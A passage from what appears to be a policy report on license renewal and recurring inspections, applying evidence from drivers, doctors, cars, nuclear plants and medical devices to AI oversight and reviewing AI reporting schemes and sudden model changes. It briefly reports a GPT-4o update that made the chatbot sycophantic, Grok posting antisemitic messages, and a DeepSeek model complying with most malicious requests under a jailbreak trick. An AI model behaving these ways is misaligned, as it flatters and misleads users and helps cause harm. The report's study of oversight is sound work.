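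Tefft suggests two explanations. Staff may notice drivers who seem unfit and send them for a medical review. In Missouri, license office staff made 27 percent of such referrals, most often because a driver had trouble walking, seemed confused or looked frail. A standard eye test would miss all of these. Or the visit may discourage people from renewing. After Florida required an eye test for drivers aged 80 and over who renewed remotely, 93 percent of those who tried to renew succeeded, but 20 percent of those eligible didn't try.

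Tefft couldn't determine which explanation mattered more. If it was the second, some of the people who stopped driving may have been safe drivers. The crash rates are also per resident, not per mile driven, so any rule that makes old people stop driving will lower them. Stopping also has dangers. Streetsblog USA (2023) reported that after Japan introduced cognitive screening for older drivers, drivers over 75 had about 3,600 fewer crashes than expected between March 2017 and December 2019, but 959 more elderly pedestrians and cyclists were in collisions.

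A more recent study, *Impact of driver licensing renewal policies on older driver crash involvement* (Hamann, Davis and colleagues, 2025), covered 13 states from 2000 to 2019. Seven of them changed how often drivers had to renew or come in person, and all seven loosened their rules. Crash rates among drivers aged 65 to 74 were 8 percent higher where they could skip some in-person renewals. Among drivers aged 75 and over, injury rates were 18 percent higher after rules had loosened, though this result was on the edge of statistical significance. Several other comparisons found no clear difference. A follow-up, *Examination of driver license renewal policies* (2026), found a larger effect in cities, where looser rules were associated with a 30 percent higher crash rate among drivers aged 75 and over.

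Renewing a license in person probably helps, at least for the oldest drivers, and the personal contact or the inconvenience seems to matter more than the tests. For AI companies, only the personal contact is likely to help. A developer with billions in revenue won't stop operating because renewal is a nuisance, but a supervisor who visits might notice that its safety team has shrunk or that nobody can explain a test result. Supervisors lose that chance if the company renews through an online form.

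### Doctors and cars

Doctors offer a better test of whether repeated training and exams improve results. In the United States, specialist boards certify that doctors are competent in their field. Doctors can practice without a certificate, so it isn't a license, but many certificates now have to be renewed much as licenses do. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* reports that when the American Board of Internal Medicine made renewal voluntary, fewer than 10 percent of eligible doctors took part. In 1990 the board began issuing certificates that lasted ten years, but doctors who already had lifetime certificates kept them.

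*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Gray et al., 2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to renew in 2001, with 974 similar internists certified in 1989, who didn't. It measured how often their elderly patients went to the hospital for problems that good outpatient care might have prevented. These hospital stays increased by almost the same amount in both groups. The margin of error was about two stays per 1,000 patients, compared with a rate of about 61, so the requirement can't have had a large effect in either direction.

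Yearly costs per patient did grow by $167 less among the doctors who had to renew, about 2.5 percent of the average cost. That is a real benefit if renewal caused it. Gray worked for the board that runs the program, so hostility to renewal is unlikely to explain the disappointing result.

*Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) compared 71 internists whose certificates had an expiry date with 34 whose certificates did not, all at four veterans' hospitals. The two groups did equally well on all ten measures of care, such as controlling patients' blood pressure and screening for colon cancer. But with only 105 doctors, the study could have missed a modest difference.

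A third study, *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status*, found better care on most measures among internists who had kept up their certification than among those who had let it lapse. But the doctors chose whether to renew, and conscientious doctors may be more likely to do so. If so, a current certificate could still help patients find a good doctor even if the renewal process doesn't improve doctors.

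A car inspection depends even less on trust, because a mechanic checks the brakes directly. In Norway, researchers randomly assigned 204,000 cars to yearly inspections for three years, a single inspection, or none. Fosser reported in *Experimental evaluation of the effects of periodic motor vehicle inspection* that the inspected cars were in better condition but had just as many accidents.

Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries* that Norway also inspected up to 20 percent of vehicles a year in random roadside checks, which may already have provided much of the benefit. The trial therefore measures what scheduled inspections add to random ones, which seems to be very little. We can't infer from it what would happen in a country with no inspections at all.

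Martín-delosReyes and colleagues found only six studies good enough to include in their review, and this was the only experiment. Two of the others found 8 or 9 percent fewer crashes among cars with more inspection, but differences between the owners could explain that. Hoagland and Woolley, in *It's No Accident*, found no significant increase in deaths from car failure after New Jersey ended its safety inspections in 2010.

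Christensen and Elvik, in *Effects on accidents of periodic motor vehicle inspection in Norway*, found that cars with more defects had more accidents and that inspections greatly reduced the defects, yet the accident rate didn't fall. One explanation they suggest is that careless owners neglect their cars and also drive badly, so an inspection makes them fix the brakes but doesn't make them drive better. Another is that some people drive less cautiously once their car is in good shape.

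Tests for AI licenses could have the same problem. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, proposes requiring companies to evaluate their models at regular intervals during training, before release, and continuously while the models are in use. This would produce much more information than a renewal form. But if a developer fixes each failure the evaluations find without changing the habits that led to it, its test results could improve much faster than its safety.

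### Questions that discourage treatment

Renewal forms can also do harm. Many American states have asked doctors applying for or renewing a medical license whether they have ever had a mental illness or been treated for one. This can discourage a doctor with depression from seeing a psychiatrist, since a doctor who avoids treatment may have nothing to declare.

*Medical Licensure Questions and Physician Reluctance to Seek Care for Mental Health Conditions* (Dyrbye et al., 2017) compared state licensing forms with a survey of 5,829 doctors. Nearly 40 percent said they would be reluctant to seek mental health treatment because it might affect their license. The odds of reluctance were 21 percent higher in states whose forms asked about more than current problems that impair a doctor's work. The difference is modest, and doctors in the other states were often reluctant too, so rewording the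 forms would solve only part of the problem.

The national federation of medical boards recommended in 2018 that any licensing question about a doctor's health cover only current impairment, and many states have since changed their forms. An AI supervisor could make a mistake similar to the one in the older forms by asking, "Have your tests ever found a dangerous capability?" and treating every yes as a mark against the company, because the easiest way to keep answering no would be to test less.

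### When the deadline passes without a decision

In the United States, a firm can often keep operating past its license's renewal date. Under section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, if the firm has made a "timely and sufficient" renewal application, its license for a continuing activity "does not expire until the application has been finally determined by the agency".

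States have similar rules. The Maryland Department of Labor (2025) told financial firms that their licenses would expire automatically on December 31, 2025, unless they had completed the renewal or had applied by December 17 and the state was still processing the request.

The rule is fair to firms, which shouldn't have to close because an agency is slow, but it also means a long dispute favors the license holder. The owner of the Indian Point nuclear plant, north of New York City, applied in 2007 to renew its licenses, and New York State opposed the application. One reactor's license was due to expire in September 2013, but the reactor kept running for another five years before the NRC renewed the license. The NRC never refused renewal, and the plant eventually closed under a settlement with the state and an environmental group.

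Agencies do have some control over this, because they can decide what counts as a sufficient application. If the rules require a firm to include recent test results, a form without them shouldn't keep the license in effect. NMLS similarly won't accept a renewal request from a company that owes a financial statement. A supervisor loses this advantage by asking for the evidence only after the firm has applied.

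Section 558(c) also shows how a renewal can shift the burden of proof. Before an agency withdraws or suspends a license, it must give the firm written notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the violation was deliberate or public health or safety requires faster action. The text doesn't require these steps when an agency refuses to renew a license.

But other laws can shift the burden back. Since 1996, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has had to renew a broadcaster's license if the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations, and shown no pattern of abuse. The FCC cannot compare the station with a rival that might do better. A station with an ordinary record is therefore unlikely to lose its license at renewal.

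### Why refusals are rare

The NRC granted its first renewal for a nuclear power plant in 2000. Over the next two decades it renewed the licenses of more than 80 reactors and refused none on the merits. The lack of refusals doesn't prove that the reviews were a formality, because applying is expensive and owners of the weakest plants may have chosen to close them instead. The reviews focus on how aging affects parts such as pipes, cables and concrete, and operators have to commit to programs for managing it. The renewal date therefore gave the NRC a chance to add requirements even when it approved the renewal.

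Still, that record gives operators little reason to expect a refusal. Regulators also have good reasons to avoid one, because closing a large power plant can immediately raise electricity prices and put hundreds of people out of work, while the accident it might prevent may never happen. Withdrawing an AI service that hospitals, schools and businesses use every day would also cause immediate disruption to prevent a harm that might never occur. People would blame the supervisor for the disruption and could reasonably ask whether it was worse than the risk.

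A regulator can refuse a renewal more easily when another company can take over the service. In 1980 the FCC refused to renew the licenses of three television stations owned by RKO General. A federal court upheld only the decision about the Boston station, on the ground that RKO had withheld information from the FCC about misconduct by its parent company. RKO lost that valuable license and went off the air in Boston in 1982, but viewers kept their television service because a different company began broadcasting on the same channel. The dispute over the renewal had started in 1969, so RKO had kept the station for 13 years before losing it.

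This suggests that an authority could make its threat to refuse renewal more believable by planning for a refusal. For example, it could require hospitals and banks that depend on one AI developer to arrange a backup. That wouldn't help if no other developer offered a comparable system, or if the alternatives had the same safety problem.

A milder penalty than taking away the license usually makes more sense. The FCC can renew a license for a shorter term, add conditions or impose a fine. The NMLS handbook includes statuses such as "Approved - Conditional" and "Approved - Deficient", which give a state options between full approval and revocation. Driver's licenses work similarly. The University of Iowa Injury Prevention Research Center (2025) reports that drivers referred for review by licensing officials were more likely to receive a restricted license, while those referred by police or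 doctors were more likely to lose theirs.

A supervisor could renew an AI company's license for six months instead of two years, forbid one risky use, stop the company from adding customers, or make it pay for an outside monitor. These penalties harm the public less than refusing renewal would, so the company has more reason to believe that the supervisor will use them.

### Europe's expiring medical device certificates

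The European Union has tried firm expiry dates for medical devices. A manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell a pacemaker, a hip implant or another device that carries significant risk. The certificate lasts at most five years and, like one issued under the AI Act, expires unless the notified body reassesses the device and extends it. Between renewals, the notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year and visit without warning at least once every five years.

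In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices, which manufacturers were to follow from 2020. The European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* records that the EU then postponed the start to May 26, 2021. Certificates issued under the old rules could remain valid until May 2024 at the latest. After that, manufacturers would need a new certificate for each device, and there weren't enough notified bodies, the organizations that issue certificates, to issue them in time. The Commission reported that by October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024.

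Unlike the American rule, the European one let a certificate expire while an application was pending. Hospitals could have lost access to devices because nobody had reviewed them yet, even though nobody had found them unsafe. Once EU lawmakers saw this risk, they created what was in effect a temporary version of the American rule. In March 2023 they extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for most implants and other high-risk devices, and to the end of 2028 for many others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September.

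This was mostly a problem of moving every device to new rules at once, so it isn't strong evidence against ordinary five-year renewals. But it is a warning for any new licensing system that depends on a small number of qualified reviewers. If they can't finish before the deadline, the authority has to either shut down products it hasn't assessed or postpone the deadline, and companies will quickly learn which to expect.

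In December 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the five-year limit on certificates. According to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*, certificates would generally have no end date, but notified bodies would still carry out audits and periodic reviews based on the device's risk. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) notes that ending the five-year renewals was a key demand of the device industry. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the broader aim as reducing uncertainty for companies and delays for patients while keeping patient safety the highest priority.

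The change was still a proposal in March 2026, when the research service published its summary. It can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both agree.

The argument for the proposal is that notified bodies could spend less time on safe, familiar devices and more on risky ones. Evidence from car inspections in Norway gives this some support, since adding scheduled inspections to random ones didn't reduce accidents. The main danger is that a manufacturer with an open-ended certificate has no reason to complain about a late review, because it can keep selling the device until the review happens. If the certificate had a fixed expiry date, the manufacturer would need the review and push for it.

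Much therefore depends on how often the reviews take place, and Baker McKenzie points out that "periodic" still has to be defined. Under the proposal, as under the old system, a notified body could put an end date on a certificate if it had good grounds. This is useful because the makers of devices that raise doubts would have to justify their certification again.

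## What have recurring reports and questionnaires about AI produced so far?

The first certificates under Europe's AI Act won't expire for years, but governments have already tried other recurring checks on AI. American insurance regulators spent much of 2026 piloting a questionnaire. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and California has collected yearly reports on self-driving cars for about a decade. China requires companies to assess their chatbots before offering them to the public.

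Recurring reports and questionnaires have given regulators a fair amount of information about companies' policies and about which questions people misunderstand, but much less about how the AI systems behave. Most of the surprising facts emerged when someone outside the company examined what it had reported on.

### Four exhibits for insurers

Insurers use AI to set prices, decide whom to cover and handle claims. US states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model rules and handbooks for examiners. In 2025 an NAIC working group drafted an "AI Systems Evaluation Tool", a set of questionnaires that a state can send to an insurer. By August 2026 NAIC was calling it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The new name is more accurate because the questionnaires supplement ordinary examinations and aren't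 evaluations by themselves.

Twelve states piloted the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool from March to September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to the draft plan in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), the states hoped to learn whether the tool helps insurers explain clearly how they govern AI, whether it helps regulators understand how insurers use AI, and what training regulators need. The plan did not list finding out whether the answers were accurate, so an insurer that clearly described controls it doesn't use could still have helped the pilot meet its goals.

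NAIC (2026) released version 5.0 of the tool for a meeting on August 31. It has four parts, called exhibits.

In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each of 13 areas of business, such as marketing, underwriting, claims and fraud detection, and how many it introduced in recent months. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that could materially affect its finances. These numbers could be useful even if nobody checks them. If an insurer reports two claims systems one year and nine the next, an examiner knows to start with claims.

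Exhibit B covers governance, and a state can send it as open questions or as a checklist. In the open version, the insurer describes what its board hears about AI, how it tests systems it built or bought, and whether the testers are independent of the developers. For systems that affect consumers, it also explains whether a person is involved in decisions, how it finds errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The checklist has 16 items about how the insurer "considers", "evaluates" or "ensures" various things, and the insurer can cite a document and page number for each. Almost any insurer with a written AI policy could complete the checklist, and an insurer without a policy could write one before responding.

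Exhibit C covers high-risk models. The insurer gives each model's name and version, the date it went into use, who built it, its known limitations, the date of its last test, and any action regulators have taken about it. An examiner can check a specific answer like a test date, but the insurer only has to "discuss" the tests and doesn't have to attach the results.

The insurer also sets the criteria for rating a model high-risk, so it can leave a model out of Exhibit C by rating it moderate. Version 5.0 partly fixes this because it adds a request for an inventory of models, with the insurer's rating of each one's risk before any safeguards. An examiner can then see which models the insurer rated lower and ask why.

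Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, including aerial images, criminal convictions, medical information, social media and voice recordings. For each type its models use, the insurer explains how they use it and whether the data came from inside the company or from a named vendor. This may be the most revealing exhibit, because an insurer can't answer it by citing a policy. If 30 insurers name the same vendor, regulators also learn that one faulty data set could affect all of them, which no single insurer could have told them.

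### How the states used the questionnaire

Regulators can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. They can also change the questions, or accept answers the insurer has already given another state if they are still current. NAIC (2026) reported in minutes of a June meeting that some states had sent the first two exhibits and were reading the answers, at least one had reached Exhibit C, and others were waiting for an examination to begin. Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire, according to the August minutes.

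The difference matters because staff conducting an examination are already entitled to inspect records and interview people. A state that sends a separate questionnaire gets a document back and may do nothing further with it.

States chose insurers by market share, type of insurance and how much they expected each company to rely on AI, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. That is a sensible way to learn about AI, but it means the answers don't show what a typical insurer does. The big companies in such a sample probably also have better records than most.

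The insurers had reason to answer carefully. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's guide, described the pilot as in effect an early examination that could influence which companies and risks regulators look at later. States could make participation mandatory. A company that gets this advice will probably have its lawyers review every answer, and lawyers tend to prefer wording that can't be used against their client.

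### The industry's objections

Trade groups heavily criticized the pilot before it started. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, December 2025) reports that several of them wrote a joint letter and called for the pilot to be voluntary.

Insurers objected most persistently to the tool's scope. For decades they have set prices with statistical formulas, especially generalized linear models, which estimate how factors such as a driver's age relate to the chance of an accident. If these count as AI, an insurer may have to report on hundreds of formulas that regulators already review in other ways. Life insurers asked the working group to leave out algorithms that don't make decisions on their own, and the regulators refused, according to minutes from NAIC (2025). In June 2026 a representative of mutual insurers asked again whether the tool would cover predictive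 and rules-based models. Coral Manning, a Wisconsin regulator who reported on the pilot, replied that the states were still collecting comments and would consider written suggestions for the next draft.

Version 5.0 compromises by keeping the older formulas but having insurers count them separately from generative and other models. A regulator who sees that a company uses only the older formulas can stop there. I think the regulators were right to keep them, because a simple formula can discriminate unfairly as easily as a complicated one.

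Lawyers who advise insurers raised other problems at the June meeting. One said that some questions meant for financial examinations looked more like consumer protection questions, and doubted that a single tool could serve both purposes. Another warned that companies may be unable to identify all the AI models they use. If so, an insurer could report inaccurate numbers in Exhibit A even when answering honestly.

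The industry also won changes in wording. According to margin notes in an earlier draft, the drafters removed the word "indirectly" from a question about AI's effects, and an industry group had suggested limiting several questions to "material" systems. Version 5.0 counts a model as directly affecting consumers only if it makes or suggests a decision. A tool that summarizes medical records for an underwriter does neither, so it would not be counted. But if the summary leaves out that an applicant has recovered from an illness, the applicant might pay more or be turned down.

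### What the pilot found

The published findings are about the questions themselves. By June, the states had noticed that insurers needed clearer definitions, that nobody was sure how large an effect had to be to count as "material", and that the requests in Exhibit A were unclear. According to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes in version 5.0, the drafters responded by separating "AI system" from "AI model", having either the regulator or the insurer state a materiality threshold, and spelling out several requests that earlier versions had only implied, including the one for an inventory.

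These repairs are useful because companies can interpret the same question differently. If one insurer counts a claims system containing six models as one, and another counts an identical system as six, a regulator comparing their answers would wrongly conclude that the second uses much more AI. It is better to find such problems with a few companies than after sending the form to all of them.

The minutes of the June and August meetings describe no case in which a state tested an insurer's answer against its records. Some states may have done so during formal examinations, whose results are confidential. At a February meeting, one participant had stressed the importance of regular public reporting on experience with the pilot (NAIC, 2026). The working group regularly reported on its schedule and drafts, but not on how many insurers tested their models, how many couldn't produce an inventory,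 or how often an answer turned out to be wrong. The states could publish these totals without identifying any company.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, was outside the pilot but gave the best description of what was missing. In August he told the working group that two companies can have the same policy and govern their AI very differently. He suggested looking for an occasion when a person overruled the system, or when monitoring found a problem and the company acted on it. When he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that there is a "human in the loop", but he hears this mostly in conversation and has not seen much documentation.

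That answer is close to boilerplate, but an examiner can learn more by asking how often the adjusters disagreed with the system. If they accepted 9,999 of the last 10,000 recommendations, either the system is excellent or the adjusters aren't really reviewing its recommendations. The examiner could find out which by reading some of the files.

The working group planned two more rounds of revision, with version 7.0 up for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting. *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists that meeting for November 14–17 in Dallas. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* reported that regulators are not required to use the tool, so even an adopted version would be optional for the states.

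Two of the pilot states have since taken different approaches. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) describes a new California survey on how insurers use and govern AI and what part vendors play, with answers due on December 30. In *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, Rodriguez (2026) reported on a proposal that would require insurers to keep testing their AI and to have a way to halt its unauthorized actions. Connecticut's approach would give examiners more to check, because testing produces results.

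### New York City's hiring audits

New York City went further than the insurance regulators by requiring a yearly outside audit. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain software to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the software.

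The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. If the software selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a low ratio and keep using the software, although the employer may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

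In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from only 13.

The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice can decide that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. Outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that uses no such software or one that ignores the law, so Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". An employer that expects an embarrassing ratio also has a reason to read the definition narrowly.

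The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring software, which is not surprising, because applicants rarely know what software rejected them. The auditors also placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and three quarters of the calls about the law never reached the department.

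The auditors then repeated one of the department's checks, a review of 32 companies. The department had found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. They could not be sure that all 17 were violations, since that depends on how each company used its software. But a few doubtful cases would not easily explain a gap this large, which suggests that the department's review was not thorough enough to tell which companies were complying.

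This is the clearest comparison of its kind for an AI law. It also took few resources, because the auditors did not need to examine any software. The law required an outside audit, but nobody reliably checked whether one had been done.

### California's driverless cars

California licenses self-driving cars. A company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the cars to the public. The DMV can refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw these permits.

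Companies that test self-driving cars must report their disengagements every year. A disengagement happens when the self-driving technology fails and switches off, or when the safety driver has to take over to keep the car safe. Reporters and investors soon began ranking companies by miles per disengagement, though the figure is a poor measure of safety.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which takeovers count. In its report for 2018, Apple described more than 76,000 takeovers and software disengagements in about 25,000 miles of driving, or about three per mile. It then began counting only "important" disengagements, and reported 28 in the next 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. The cars can't have improved several thousandfold in a few months, so the narrower definition must explain most of the drop. Apple at least gave both figures and explained the change.

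A company can also improve the figure by testing on quiet suburban streets, or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. The reports cover only testing, so a company stops reporting its cars' miles when they enter commercial service and the public starts using them. Kyle Vogt, a founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in a 2020 essay that disengagements are a poor measure of whether a car is ready for the public.

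Cruise's experience shows how disengagement reports can miss serious software failures. For 2022, the company reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles with safety drivers, among the best results in California. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Even in a test car, this failure would have appeared in a disengagement report only if a safety driver had stepped in, because the software never detected it.

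Cruise met with the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV asked for the full video and received it ten days after the meeting. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

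Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had meant to play all of it but had probably run into internet problems. The firm also concluded that they had decided to rely on the video to show the dragging instead of mentioning it themselves. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. The firm found poor judgment and a hostile attitude to regulators but no evidence of a plan to deceive them.

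Federal authorities were stricter about what Cruise had put in writing. Its first crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also left out the dragging, and Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

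The suspension is a rare example of an authority quickly taking away an AI company's permission to operate. It was easier than closing a nuclear plant because San Francisco still had taxis, buses and a rival robotaxi service. The DMV acted on one crash, one recording and a tip from another agency, and the yearly reports played no part in the decision.

California has since changed what it collects. In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the yearly disengagement reports with more frequent reports on events such as system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in the road. It also proposed penalties short of suspension, such as limits on how many cars a company can run or where they can drive. Since July 2026, a separate state law has let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Companies should find it harder to improve their record on these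 notices by redefining terms, because police officers write them.

### China's filings for chatbots

China's filing requirement for public chatbots works much like a license. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. Officials can send the filing back, and the company has to wait for their approval. More than 300 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

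The assessment is unusually specific. A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks, among them undermining state power, discrimination, and infringing people's privacy. The company can carry out the assessment itself or hire somebody else to do it. It has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks, and these are the main pass marks:

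| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last row is a clever addition because it also requires the chatbot to answer ordinary questions about subjects such as Chinese history and politics. Otherwise, a company could pass by having its chatbot refuse anything sensitive.

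Pass marks make the results comparable, which the insurers' essays about governance are not. But a pass isn't necessarily good evidence of safety. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, whether those answers are mildly biased jokes or instructions for making a weapon. The company also writes the questions, so it can train the model on them, or on very similar ones, before the test.

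The regulator can address this by asking its own questions. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models in batches. An employee of one company said its model failed at first, for reasons that were never made clear, and passed after several months of adjustments. Keeping the official questions secret makes them harder to prepare for, but it also leaves companies guessing about what they did wrong.

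The company is supposed to reassess the model after an important update, but whether it does depends largely on which updates it considers important. Companies must also update their test questions at least monthly, so they should always have current material for a new assessment.

There is little public evidence on whether the self-assessments are accurate, because neither the companies nor the regulator publish them. Outside tests may indicate what they miss. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one of the models complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. This doesn't show that any filing was false, because the center ran copies of the models without the public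 service's filters, and a model can pass a test of plain questions but still fail when someone tries to trick it. The center is also part of a government that competes with China over AI, so it would help if a neutral laboratory repeated the tests.

### Developers' reports about themselves

The largest set of developers' answers to the same questions comes from the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched in February 2025. Developers voluntarily describe how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. Twenty organizations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

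The OECD's summary of that round, published in September 2025, found that many participants described similar methods, such as having people attack a model to find its weaknesses before release. Large technology companies tended to describe more advanced methods than smaller organizations did, and most participants' tools for labeling AI-generated content were still at an early stage. The summary is a helpful survey of what developers consider good practice, but most answers describe processes and contain few numbers or failures, so readers can't tell from them which company's models are safer. Companies also take part voluntarily and nobody tests their answers, so there is no reason to expect them to report bad news.

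Readers can learn much more about a developer when an outside reviewer has access to the evidence, as a November 2026 review of Anthropic shows. Anthropic's August risk report covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Such a speedup matters for safety because dangerous abilities could arrive before the company or anyone else is prepared for them. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and concluded that it understated the speedup.

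Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, and said it had not yet observed that much acceleration from current ones.

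The company could have understated how much AI speeds up research without lying, because the effect is difficult to measure and the pace may have changed between August and October. But only insiders could normally judge the disputed fact, and without METR the public would have had only the company's version.

Readers still can't check METR's version, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and publishing the evidence might have made the race between developers worse. But the company under review decided what to withhold, and outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about data they can't see. A government supervisor with its own right to the data could at least read the redacted parts and check whether the reason for hiding them was genuine.

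### Where the new information came from

In nearly all of these cases, the company had a large say in what it reported on. An insurer decides which models are high-risk, a New York employer decides whether its software falls under the rules, and a Chinese developer writes its own test questions, so each can get a good result without lying. Apple's figures changed greatly when it redefined a word, and anyone who saw only the second figure would have been badly misled.

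Routine questions sometimes turned up something new. Apple's report showed the effect of its new definition because it also included the old count. The insurance pilot found a confusion between systems and models that would have made any comparison between companies unreliable. Exhibit D could reveal more if regulators combine the answers and look for vendors that many insurers share.

The more important discoveries needed a second source. The comptroller's auditors rechecked 32 companies the city had already reviewed, the DMV asked for the full video after hearing from another agency, and METR looked at internal data. Only METR needed the company's cooperation. The city could have done the comptroller's check itself at any time in the previous two years.

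## How soon does an examination of a deployed AI system go out of date?

An accurate report on an AI system can be out of date within a week, because a developer can alter a chatbot for millions of users in an afternoon. Bank ratings also go out of date within months, but a bank's loans change more slowly than a chatbot.

How long a finding stays current depends on its subject. Test results for one model may go out of date at the next release, which at OpenAI's recent pace comes about ten weeks later. A finding about how the company decides what to release can stay true for years.

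### What can change between examinations

A developer can replace the model, reword its instructions, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards without needing a new license. These changes also affect each other. A model that sometimes misreads its instructions is a nuisance when it only drafts emails, but can do real damage once it can send them.

A system's users and the tasks they bring to it can change even if the developer changes nothing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year earlier. An examiner who tested ChatGPT in 2024 mainly on schoolwork and programming would have learned little about how it advised people in distress.

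### Updates that changed behavior within days

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people had used the update, the update with new instructions, and the old version again, all under the name GPT-4o.

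Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. The update also combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI later concluded that together they may have caused the problem.

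The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed even faster. Late on July 7, 2025, xAI updated some code that Grok relied on. Grok then began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, the update had brought back a set of instructions that the company had stopped using. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. An earlier change to Grok's instructions, in February, had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

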